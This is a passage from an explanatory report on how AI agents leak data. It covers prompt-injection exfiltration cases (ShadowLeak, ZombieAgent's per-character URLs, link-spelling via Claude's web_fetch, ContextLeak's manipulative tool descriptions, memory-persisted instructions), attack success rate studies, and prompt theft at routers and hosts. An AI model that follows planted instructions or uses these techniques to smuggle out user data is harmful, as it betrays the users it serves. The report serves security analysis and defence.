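Anthropic patched each problem Meged reported and paid him a reward each time. But he learned from each patch which actions were now treated as safe or unsafe, and he found another way around the restrictions. By the last round, his method needed no outgoing connection to an attacker and wrote nothing to files or logs. It is unclear whether Anthropic has blocked that method too. Meged thinks the software should check again when it uses a result, because a command that is safe to run may produce output that is unsafe to publish.

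The other two companies' tools had related weaknesses. Google's Gemini CLI failed to enforce a restriction set by the project's operator, and Google published a security advisory with the maximum severity score of 10. In OpenAI's Codex, one stage of a process could leave material in a shared workspace that the next stage would trust. Meged found these flaws in tests, and Help Net Security mentions no thefts by real attackers. His company sells automated security testing and benefits from attention to such flaws, but the advisory and the rewards show that two of the vendors took his reports seriously.

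### A tool that takes the context as its input

An agent can also send data directly to the attacker's software. When an agent uses a tool, it sends the tool some input, such as the name of a city for a weather tool. If the user has installed a tool that an attacker wrote, its code can forward that input to the attacker. But the tool gets only what the agent puts in the input, so a malicious weather tool would normally get only the city's name.

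In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to make the agent send much more. The agent chooses its tools by reading their names and descriptions, which are part of its context and which the attacker controls. Jia and colleagues' descriptions present the tool as a standard first step for every task and suggest that it needs the full conversation to work correctly, without openly ordering the agent to reveal anything.

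They trained a small language model to write these descriptions. It produced many candidates, and the researchers tried them out on an agent with 800 simulated users. A candidate scored 0 if the agent didn't choose the tool. If the agent did choose it, the score was 1 plus a number of up to 1 for how well the input reproduced the context. Half of that number depended on the length of the input and half on its similarity to the original text, which they calculated as

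similarity = 1 − (word edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text).

If a context has 100 words and the agent passes on the first 80 unchanged, the similarity is 0.8. The training model learned to write descriptions more like those that scored highest.

They then tested the results on new simulated users. When the target was the user's request, the agent chose the malicious tool for 92% of users, and the text it sent had an average similarity of 0.99 to the original. For conversation history, the figures were 89% and 0.85. When the target was the list of the user's other tools, the agent chose the malicious tool for 86% of users. It revealed an average of 65% of the tool names for those users, or about 56% across all users. A list of tools can reveal a person's employer or a health condition.

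Several common defences don't address this attack. The tool never opens a protected file, so file permissions and encryption don't help. Programs that check descriptions for malicious wording mostly look for explicit commands, which these descriptions don't contain. Some models were trained further to resist manipulated descriptions, but they also became worse at choosing legitimate tools.

Nobody is known to have used ContextLeak on real people. The study assumes that the user has already installed the malicious tool, which is harder for an attacker to arrange than sending an email. Each simulated user also had only three to five other tools, so the agent had few alternatives to the malicious one. No single vendor can fix the weakness, because it lies in how agents choose tools. Users can avoid the attack by not installing tools from unknown authors, and the operators of tool catalogues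 can remove malicious tools they recognise.

### ShadowLeak, the ban on altered addresses, and ZombieAgent

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows why closing an exit can be difficult. Its Deep Research feature reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and let it search the web at the same time, which provides all three parts of the trifecta.

*ShadowLeak* describes an attack that researchers at the security company Radware reported to OpenAI in June 2025. The attacker sends the user an email about a staff reorganisation, with hidden instructions for the agent to find an employee's name and home address in the inbox, add them to the end of a URL, and open it. When the user asks for a report on the day's emails, the agent reads the message and opens the URL, which sends the details to the attacker.

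The researchers needed several attempts to make this work. The agent refused when they asked directly for personal data and when they pretended that the user had approved the transfer. It also treated their web address as suspicious. They could see parts of its reasoning, which helped them find out why the attempts failed. In the version that worked, the model first encoded the name and address as a string of characters that looked meaningless. The software that handled web requests then received this string instead of readable personal data, and let it through. According to Radware, this version succeeded every time in repeated tests.

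EchoLeak sent data from the victim's browser, where a company's security software might have detected it. ShadowLeak sent the data from OpenAI's own servers, so the victim's employer could not have seen the request. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025 and marked it as resolved on 3 September. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* finds no evidence of a public campaign against real victims. This lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for EchoLeak, because victims would have had little chance of noticing an attack.

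OpenAI also banned ChatGPT from altering URLs, so the model could open a URL exactly as received but could not add anything to the end. This seems to solve the problem, because the attacker doesn't know the employee's address in advance and so can't write it into a URL in the email.

On 26 September, about three weeks after OpenAI marked ShadowLeak as resolved, Radware reported a way around the ban. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the new email contained a separate, complete web address for each letter, each digit and the space. To send a name, ChatGPT opened the address for its first letter, then the address for its second, and so on. ChatGPT never altered an address, and the attacker read the name from the order of the requests in his server's log.

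The ban failed because the choice of which fixed address to request carries information. A choice among *N* equally likely options carries log₂ *N* bits, so with 37 addresses, each request transmits one character, or up to about 5.2 bits. A 16-character string carries up to 83 bits and takes 16 requests, whereas ShadowLeak could have sent it in one.

Requests may arrive out of order, so Radware made a separate set of addresses for each position in the string. An "a" in the first position has a different address from an "a" in the second. A string of 16 characters therefore needs 37 × 16 = 592 addresses, although ChatGPT opens only 16. An attacker can also reduce the number of requests by supplying more addresses. Having one for every pair of characters would take 37² = 1,369 addresses, ignoring position, and reduce the requests for the same string to eight.

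This method sends one character per request, so it is too slow for large files. A document of 20,000 characters would take 20,000 requests, which OpenAI could easily detect. But a 16-digit payment card number would take only 16, and many passwords would take fewer. Radware's version converted everything to lower case, which would spoil most passwords, but an attacker could include capitals and punctuation by adding more addresses. The ban therefore limited how much an attacker could steal, but it did not protect short secrets, which are often the most valuable.

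Radware also used ChatGPT's memory feature to make the attack continue after the first theft. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking memory once ChatGPT had used a connected service such as Gmail in the same conversation, but ChatGPT could still use memory first and the connected service afterwards. If the user shared a malicious file, ChatGPT could save an instruction to read a particular email from the attacker before answering any message. It would then follow that email's instructions in every new conversation. In another version, ChatGPT sent out addresses from the user's inbox, and the attacker's server sent the same malicious email to each of them.

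OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, nearly 12 weeks after the report. ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user has typed it into the conversation, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*. An attacker's newly created addresses will normally meet neither condition. Radware reports no real victims. It sells protection against such attacks, but an outside reviewer at Bugcrowd, which handles reports for OpenAI, also reproduced this one.

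### The same idea in Claude's web_fetch

Claude opens web pages with a tool called web_fetch. To guard against this kind of theft, Anthropic did not let Claude construct web addresses. When the company released the tool to developers in September 2025, it still warned them against using it where Claude handles both untrusted input and sensitive data, as Willison noted in *Claude API*.

In Claude's chat application, the tool for opening web pages could open addresses that the user had entered or that Claude's search tool had returned, and it could follow links on pages it had already opened. Willison (2026) described how Ayush Paul used those links to get data out. The application can remember past conversations, so it has private data even when the user has connected no other service.

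Paul built a website that showed Claude a false explanation of why it had to find the user's profile, with a link for each letter of the alphabet. Each link led to another page of letters, and by following them Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. The site displayed this material only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the site would have seen nothing unusual.

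With 26 links on each page, each step carries up to 4.7 bits, slightly less than in ZombieAgent. Claude had to open each page before it could see the links to the next, so Paul didn't need extra addresses to keep the letters in order. His server could create the pages as Claude reached them, so he didn't have to send every address in advance either. Much the same idea still worked on another company's product six months after Radware published the ZombieAgent method.

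Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and it paid him no reward. By 15 July 2026, when Willison wrote about the attack, the company had stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. Paul had demonstrated the method himself, and Willison mentions no other victims. Claude can still open pages that its search tool returns, and ChatGPT can still open a link from an email if a public index lists it. So an attacker who wanted to send data through a set of fixed addresses would first have to get those addresses into search results or that index.

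## How much effort do these attacks take against current agents?

Each attack in the previous section worked at least once, but a demonstration doesn't show how many earlier versions failed. Radware's researchers needed several attempts before ChatGPT sent out an employee's address. Success rates are more informative, but published rates for indirect prompt injection range from 0% to over 95%.

Much of that range comes from differences between the tests. In a fixed attack, the tester sends the same text to every system. In an adaptive attack, the tester sees how the target responds and rewrites the text until it works. Results also depend on the model and the software around it, which may check an action before the agent takes it. Some researchers count any harmful action as a success, while others also require the agent to hide the action from the user. The success rate per attempt also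 differs from the share of targets that an attacker can eventually beat.

### Fixed wordings and adaptive attacks

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, gave a simulated agent a fake login token and asked it to summarise a web page that contained instructions to send the token to an outside server. They tried ten kinds of attack, 20 times each. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, leaked the token in 19.5% of trials, GPT-4o mini in 10.0%, and the larger GPT-4o in none.

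These results suggest that a capable model can recognize such attacks, but each kind of attack had a single wording, and most were fairly blunt. The researchers then reworded one attack so that sending the token looked like a routine technical step. GPT-4o leaked the token in 40% of trials across eight versions, including the original. Two versions worked every time. Five paraphrases of one of those two had success rates that ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. An attacker who picked three of the five at random would have a 96% chance that at least one worked.

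A rate from a fixed test therefore depends heavily on the wordings the researchers chose, as Rahman and Kim say of their own figures. It also varies by chance. The same test on GPT-4o produced 64 leaks in 160 trials one time and 51 another.

Rewording took little effort only when the researchers started from a text that already worked. They also wrote 13 new pretexts from scratch, and none worked in 130 trials. All 48 attempts against the ChatGPT product failed too. That product adds its own instructions and safety software and may run a different model, and the researchers couldn't tell what had stopped the attacks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its rates are a poor guide to the newest agents, but the problem with fixed wordings applies to tests of any model.

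An adaptive attacker can automate the rewording. A program proposes attack texts, tries them on the target, scores the results and uses the best texts to write the next batch. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such programs and a competition with over 500 people to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

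Two of the defences try to keep the model focused on the user's request. Spotlighting separates trusted text from the rest with special markers, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. In another 2025 study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues got past all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

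These results are strong evidence that a defence shouldn't be trusted just because it stops known attacks, but weaker evidence that attacks take little effort. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. One older automatic method they mention takes 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to produce 20 tokens of attack text. They also found that skilled people still routinely do better than automatic methods.

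But automatic methods are improving. Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*, split a malicious instruction into two incomplete pieces, hid them in a long document and added a cue for the agent to combine them. After each run, one language model scored how far the attack had got and explained what went wrong, and another rewrote the pieces. Across seven models in simulated email, GitHub and Slack accounts, the average success rate was 61.4%, compared with 32.8% for a similar search that kept the instruction in one piece. Both figures are for attacks already refined against the target, so they aren't comparable with a success rate per attempt. The method also requires the attacker to run the same agent repeatedly and see what it does, which is possible with the attacker's own account on a commercial product but not with a company's private agent.

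### A competition against 13 models

A public competition that offered $40,000 in prizes gives a better idea of how often a single attempt succeeds. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts (about 3%) succeeded. The researchers include staff of several companies whose models they tested and of the British and American government institutes for AI security.

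Each contestant saw a conversation in which an agent was doing an ordinary job, such as checking email or reviewing code. The contestant could fill in one piece of outside content, such as the text of a message, and had to use it to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no sign of the attack.

Attacks succeeded against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, an average of one success in 200 attempts, to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or about one in 12. At one attempt a minute, 200 attempts would take a little over three hours.

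The success rate depends heavily on how it is counted. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its answer met the other criteria in only about half of those cases. The 16% may be the more relevant figure for a thief who needs the data only once, since he might not care whether the victim finds out later. Contestants could also try an attack privately before submitting it to the judges. The researchers divide successes by all attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2%, while dividing by the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8%.

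An attacker who wants something specific faces worse odds than the averages suggest. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 but succeeded in only 13 of 37 scenarios, so the most likely result for any particular theft from an agent running on that model was that no contestant would manage it. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded in all 37.

Attacks that worked were often reusable. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, which told the agent it was in a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 attacks based on it came from one person, but an attacker with no particular skill could have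 done well by copying them.

Newer models may resist attacks better. The rerun attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But more capable models aren't necessarily more resistant. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relation, possibly due to chance, between a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge and its resistance to attack. Resistance depended more on which company trained the model.

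The competition also made the attacker's job easier. Contestants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, whereas a real attacker would have to guess what the victim had asked and which tools the agent had. The researchers therefore describe their rates as an upper limit for attacks that have a single chance to influence the agent. But that limit applies only to these contestants and their methods, and a better attack would raise it.

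### No successes in 720 attempts

The strongest evidence that attacks have become difficult comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside company. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results. In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent acts without asking the user to approve each step. Instead, one program scans tool results for planted instructions, and another checks each action before the agent takes it.

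Trajectory Labs used versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available on 17 July 2026. It wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic didn't see beforehand, and ran each ten times. An attack counted as a success if it would have led to an irreversible harmful action, such as sending out sensitive data, committing financial fraud or stealing login details.

| Agent and model | Setting | Attack success rate |
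|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% for each |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | No additional safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review, a similar automatic check | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

If the 0.09% covers three models with 720 attempts each, two of 2,160 attempts succeeded. Nearly all of these attacks therefore failed against the Claude models even without auto mode. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the automatic check stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

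Auto mode's checks don't stop every attack on their own. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to see whether auto mode's action-checking program would block them. After Anthropic improved the program, it still missed 7% of the attacks. Anthropic says these attacks were unusually malicious, so the rate on ordinary work should be different.

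Anthropic paid for the test and published a result in its own favour, which deserves some scepticism, but the test had sensible features. Anthropic couldn't prepare for the scenarios, and the attacks were strong enough to beat GPT-5.6 Sol nearly one time in five. Trajectory Labs also used the same browser connection for both agents. That connection left out the protections in each company's own browser extension, so the results describe the models better than they describe the complete products. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, which could change OpenAI's score.

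The larger problem is that the attacks were fixed. Trajectory Labs refined them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then used them on newer models without refining them further. Anthropic may also have trained its newer models on other attacks that had worked against their predecessors. The organisers of the public competition, for example, gave each company the attacks that had worked against its models. The results are good evidence that the newer models resist attacks that worked on an older one, but they don't show how the newer models would do against someone who spent a week studying them.

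### How much 720 failures can prove

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all 720 fail is (1 − *p*)⁷²⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.4%.

At that rate, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 720 failures aren't enough to show that.

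In fact, the attempts were not independent, because each scenario accounted for ten of them. A model that sees through a planted text once will probably do so again. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the highest compatible rate rises to

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4%.

The right limit is somewhere between the two, depending on how similar the ten runs of each scenario were. The competition suggests they would be quite similar. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already beaten a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model, even though very few new attempts against those models succeeded.

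Real attempts depend on each other too. At a success rate of 0.5% and about 324 attempts per scenario, independent attempts would have beaten Claude Opus 4.5 in around 30 of the competition's 37 scenarios, but contestants beat it in 13. Contestants spread their attempts unevenly, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap also suggests that some scenarios were much easier than others. An attacker facing a hard scenario can't count on succeeding by sending the same text 200 times.

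Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. He can learn from his failures and test emails on his own account first, so the victim might receive only the email that works. If the product has many users, an email that works on one of them may work on thousands. But the vendor may notice the attack and block it for everyone at once.

Willison argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will find the remaining 1%. This argument is persuasive for a widely used product, where an attacker can practice as often as he likes. It applies less clearly to a private agent that outsiders can't test and that alerts its owner after a few suspicious messages. The owner can limit the number of attempts, but a well-informed attacker may need only a few.

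### Attacks on auto mode since the test

Willison agreed that auto mode was better than asking users to approve every step, but he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. He described an attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. In it, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some files with a helper program before running the package's tests. This is a normal requirement, but the attacker wrote the helper program, and it sends out whatever data it can find.

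Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026) reported that Johann Rehberger, who had found the earlier gap in Claude's list of allowed domains, had attacked Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. The agent downloaded an archive and ran code that looked harmless but loaded the attacker's program from the archive. In a few runs, Claude detected the program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Anthropic had not commented publicly when The Next Web covered the attack.

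Rehberger put the success rate at up to 80%. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives the counts behind this figure, which are three successes in five runs for the main version and three in five and four in five for two variants. Rehberger cautioned that the samples were small, and three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even a 15% success rate would be much higher than none in 720.

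The attack doesn't strictly contradict Anthropic's result. Claude misjudged what a piece of code would do, but as a reader pointed out to Willison, it never followed malicious instructions from the website, so this was not a classic prompt injection. That distinction is useful for designing defences, but either way the attacker's program is running on the data owner's computer.

The *Exploit Brief* from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, describes an attack that does use planted text. The institute spread instructions through the source code of a software library. When a user asked an agent to check the library for security flaws, the agent ran the attacker's code. The attack worked on Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in auto-review, both with default settings. One of the Claude models was Sonnet 5, which had resisted all the attacks in the Trajectory Labs test.

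These cases only partly fit the description "little effort". Rehberger has studied such attacks for years, and Willison considers him one of the most credible researchers in the field, so his results don't show what an ordinary thief could do. But expertise is needed mainly to find an attack. Once someone publishes it in enough detail, other people can repeat it with little effort until the vendor fixes the flaw.

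### Can any set of guardrails be complete?

Some researchers argue that vendors can never fix all such flaws. In June 2026 NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* by NIST scientist Vassilev (2025), adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement.

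Vassilev starts with the infinitely many prompts that a policy blocks. For a blocked prompt *x* and a whole number *n*, he considers the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.

Suppose a checking program could prove, for some prompt *x*, the true statement that no program shorter than *n* bits outputs *x*. Someone could then write a program that searches all prompts and proofs until it finds such a case, and outputs the prompt. Only the number *n* changes in this program, and writing it down takes about log₂ *n* bits (20 for one million), so for a large enough *n* the whole program is shorter than *n* bits. But it outputs *x*, which contradicts the statement it found a proof of. The checking program therefore can't prove the statement, even though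 it is true.

Vassilev's proof doesn't seem to establish its conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful, and *x* is by definition a prompt that the policy already blocks. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is also a simple counterexample to the broad claim. It would make the system useless, but it is finite and complete, and it lets no attack through.

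*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no guardrail that decides which programs an agent may run can both block every program that behaves dangerously and allow every program that doesn't. A guardrail can still stop every dangerous program if it also blocks some harmless ones, for example by not letting the agent run any programs at all.

Such proofs also don't show how often a guardrail will fail, or how much work it takes to find a failure. A guardrail that fails once in ten attempts and one that fails once in a trillion are both incomplete, but only the first is easy to beat. Nasr and colleagues note that many real security mechanisms are safe only because breaking them would take more computation than anyone can manage. A defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day doesn't offer that protection.

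Vassilev's proof does not show attackers how to find a prompt that works. In NIST's announcement, he says the aim of security is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. He recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and limit the damage from those they miss. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) similarly recommends that a policy state which errors it tolerates, how often, and against what kind of adversary.

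By that standard, the models in the 2025 competition took little effort to attack, since about one in 200 attempts succeeded against even the most resistant of them. The newest Claude models seem to take more effort, but we can't tell how much more from the Trajectory Labs test, because its attackers had no chance to adapt to them.

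## Who else can read what is sent to a model?

A thief who can read requests on their way to a model gets the exact text that the user's software sent. He doesn't need to trick the model, so better guardrails don't stop him. But he has to control, break into or work for one of the companies that carry or store the requests. There may be several such companies, and the user may know only one by name.

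### The path of a request

Suppose the man with the interview notes switches to a cheap agent from a small software company. The agent sends its context, including the notes, over an encrypted connection. This encryption protects data only between two machines. The receiving machine decrypts the request and, if it isn't the final destination, forwards the text over a new encrypted connection.

A request first goes to the software company's server. To save money, that company may use a router, a service that accepts requests for many models and forwards each one to a company whose computers run the model, called a host. Routers often choose the cheapest host. The request may also pass through a reseller, which sells access to models that other companies run.

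| Place on the path | What someone there can read | What else they can do |
|---|---|---|
| User's device | Everything the agent opens | Change any request or answer |
| Connection between two machines | Size, timing and destination of the encrypted data | Block the connection |
| Software company's server | Full request and answer | Add instructions, keep logs |
| Router | Full request and answer | Choose the next stop, change the answer |
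| Reseller | Full request and answer | Keep logs, change the answer |
| Host | Full request and answer | Keep logs, forward the request elsewhere |

A request usually contains much more than the user's latest question, because the agent typically resends earlier messages, file contents and tool results each time. Security Arsenal, a security company, describes a decoy server that strangers found, relabelled with the names of popular models and added to directories of free services. A real coding agent then connected to it and sent its conversation history, lists of files and folders, and a description of every tool it could run on the developer's computer.

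An agent can also send out secrets without anyone attacking it. One security vendor reported that a coding assistant had sent a file of passwords to an outside AI service in ten sessions. Once an agent opens such a file, its software sends the contents to the model's host with the next request. Even if the host is honest, the passwords are now on another company's computers.

### A test of 428 routers

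Routers let developers manage all their keys in one place and switch hosts when one fails. But *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that a coding agent's answers can contain file edits and commands, so a malicious router that rewrites them can change what the agent does on the developer's computer.

In spring 2026 Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid and 400 free routers for *Your Agent Is Mine*, the study behind the earlier figure of 17 routers that touched planted cloud credentials. They also found that nine of the routers, about 2%, inserted malicious code into answers. The test could catch a router that used a planted key or altered an answer, but not one that only kept a copy of a business plan. However, most of the routers were free, so the rates are weak evidence about established companies that charge for routing.

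Customers could check a router's software instead of trusting its owner. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) presents AEGIS, a router that runs in a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a computer that the computer's owner can't look into. Before sending a request, the customer's software checks a signed statement of which program is running there. AEGIS blocked all four attacks in the study's tests. But it protects only the router, and the host still has to receive the text in a form the model can process.

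### Two million prompts with planted secrets

Dragos, an industrial security company, ran a much larger test between July and November 2026. A team led by its chief research officer, HD Moore, sent about two million prompts to AI services. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), each prompt contained a unique web address and fake keys to an empty account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider.

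Moore sent each secret in only one request to one provider, so when someone used a key, he could look up which request it came from. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* explains that the team also studied error messages and requests for images to work out where prompts went. They mapped about 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system they couldn't identify.

The most serious finding was evidence of break-ins at three or more hosts, the earliest beginning in mid-July. In the worst case, thieves stole about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October and tested some within hours. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that they checked whether the keys opened stored files or lists of other passwords. They also tried to switch on AI models at the account owner's expense and create new users so they could get back in later. Across the study, thieves used the planted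 keys for tens of thousands of AWS calls. The three hosts didn't know about the break-ins until Dragos told them.

Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before running the model. Moore concluded that someone was copying requests as they entered the host's systems. No improvement to a model could have protected these keys, because no model had processed them.

Other leaks involved no break-in. Moore sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and watched which secrets people later used. He concluded that several resellers had logged prompts and passed them to people who tried the credentials. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, the resellers used the marketplace's standard logging features.

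Moore also found that computers at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the planted web addresses from more than half of the requests he sent to its models between July and October. They did so for about two-thirds of the requests he had marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider promises not to store prompts and responses after answering. Requests sent through some US hosts that offered the laboratory's models had the same result. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* names MiniMax as the company that received the data, through intermediaries including Novita and Atlas Cloud.

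*Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes an address that someone in China first opened 24 days after Moore sent it in a prompt. Several other devices then opened it too. A program may open an address in a prompt for an innocent reason, such as fetching a page that the user seems to want summarised, but that explains these visits less well. Another address turned up in a company's internal chat in China. At least some of the text had therefore survived long after the model answered, although the visits don't show whether anyone trained a model on it.

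### How far the Dragos results apply

One stolen key per 10,000 prompts (200 in two million) is a poor estimate of anyone's risk, because Moore spread his prompts over many services and thieves were active at only some of them, some of the time. A customer whose requests all went through a compromised host could have had every one copied. Dragos believes the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' requests along with the planted ones.

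Like the router test, the study can miss a thief who copies a prompt but doesn't use the web address or keys in it, perhaps because he recognises them as bait. The number of prompts that someone read is therefore at least the number of planted secrets that someone used.

The reported problems involved hosts that run other companies' models, resellers, and one laboratory that received data both directly and through intermediaries. They don't show that large providers leak prompts that customers send them directly. Moore recommends a major provider for customers who can't run a model on their own computers, which suggests he considers direct access safer, but his advice isn't a measurement of how safe the major providers are.

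### What OpenRouter and the hosts did

OpenRouter, a router that thousands of developers use, responded on 22 November, three days after Dragos published the study. It removed three hosts and withdrew the ZDR label from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one host's connection for one model. According to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, some of these withdrawals were precautions. OpenRouter notified customers who might have lost data and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is adapting Dragos's method to keep testing hosts, and an endpoint has to pass a check before it gets the label back.

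Four hosts have described incidents of their own, which ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises.

| Host | Its explanation | Data affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | A coding agent exposed a key on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored prompts | Samples from June and July for three models |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server and took credentials from it | Requests for one DeepSeek model on 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
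| Novita | A configuration error sent requests to MiniMax's own service | Some requests for MiniMax models from 28 May to 11 November |
| Atlas Cloud | An incident involving another company | Not specified; it withdrew its models from OpenRouter during security tests |

ENTER.CO says the three hosts that OpenRouter removed were Together AI, Phala and Novita. This is unconfirmed, because OpenRouter had not named them by 1 December and Network Security Magazine treats the disclosures as separate from the removals. Novita's explanation does fit the visits that Moore recorded from a Chinese laboratory. Phala's incident also falls within the period when thieves stole about 200 planted keys, but many hosts were operating then.

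Phala sells a private service based on trusted execution environments, which AEGIS also uses. It is unclear whether the server the attacker broke into had this protection. Customers can't assume that a company protects every request this way just because it offers such a service.

Together AI's leak began with a common mistake. In November 2025 the security company Wiz reported that 65% of 50 leading AI companies had leaked passwords or keys on GitHub, according to TechRadar's *Leading AI companies keep leaking their own information on GitHub*. Wiz sells cloud security, so it has an interest in such findings. The figure doesn't measure how many of the keys gave access to customers' prompts, but one such key was enough to expose them at Together AI.

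### What zero data retention protects

According to OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention*, customers can restrict their requests to endpoints with a zero data retention policy. The setting selects hosts by their stated policies, but it can't stop a host from breaking its policy. Moore similarly says that a privacy setting "only binds the first hop". ConductAtlas, a service that analyses companies' terms, reads OpenRouter's privacy policy as saying that OpenRouter doesn't control or guarantee how hosts handle data.

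Another gateway, Tangle, is more cautious. According to its *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)*, some of its operators report for themselves which provider they use, and Tangle can't verify where their requests go, so it excludes these operators when a customer asks for ZDR.

Even a host that keeps its promise can't protect a request from an intruder who copies it on arrival. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, quotes the warning that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". But ZDR still limits how much an intruder can take. If a host keeps prompts for *T* days and an intruder has access for *d* days, he can read about

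*T* + *d* days of prompts.

An intruder who has access for two days can take 32 days of prompts if the host stores them for 30 days, but only those two days' prompts if it stores none. The outsider who downloaded Together AI's samples from June and July could do so only because the company had stored them.

Large providers have been reconsidering ZDR because they want to look for misuse, such as an attacker splitting a harmful task into many harmless-looking requests. Since June 2026 Anthropic has required business customers who use Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their conversations for 30 days, and the same rule applies to Mythos 5. In August it confirmed plans to let customers with ZDR agreements keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers instead.

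OpenAI is testing a different approach. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system that looks for misuse across related requests and sends the company a narrow warning signal without storing the conversations. If it works as described, it won't create a store of prompts that a thief could steal. OpenAI had tried it only with early customers in August, so there is little outside evidence about it.

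### Open servers, shared links and stolen keys

Some leaks have made prompts public. Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* describes an unprotected server belonging to Vyro AI, which makes the image generator ImagineArt and two chatbots. Anyone who found the server could read 116 gigabytes of live logs, including users' prompts and tokens that could let a stranger take over their accounts. The logs covered only two to seven days at a time, but search engines for internet-connected devices had listed the server about two months before the researchers found it. Someone who checked repeatedly could have collected far more than a week of prompts.

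In August 2025, conversations with ChatGPT and Grok appeared in Google's search results. Users had created links to share these conversations, and the linked pages were open to everyone, including search engines. OpenAI removed the feature. Conversations that nobody had shared were not exposed in this way.

A breach at a provider's supplier doesn't always expose prompts. In November 2025 an attacker stole data from Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's developer website. In *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach*, Shrivastava (2025) reports that the data included names, email addresses and approximate locations of OpenAI's API customers. According to OpenAI, it included no prompts, passwords or keys, because Mixpanel didn't have them.

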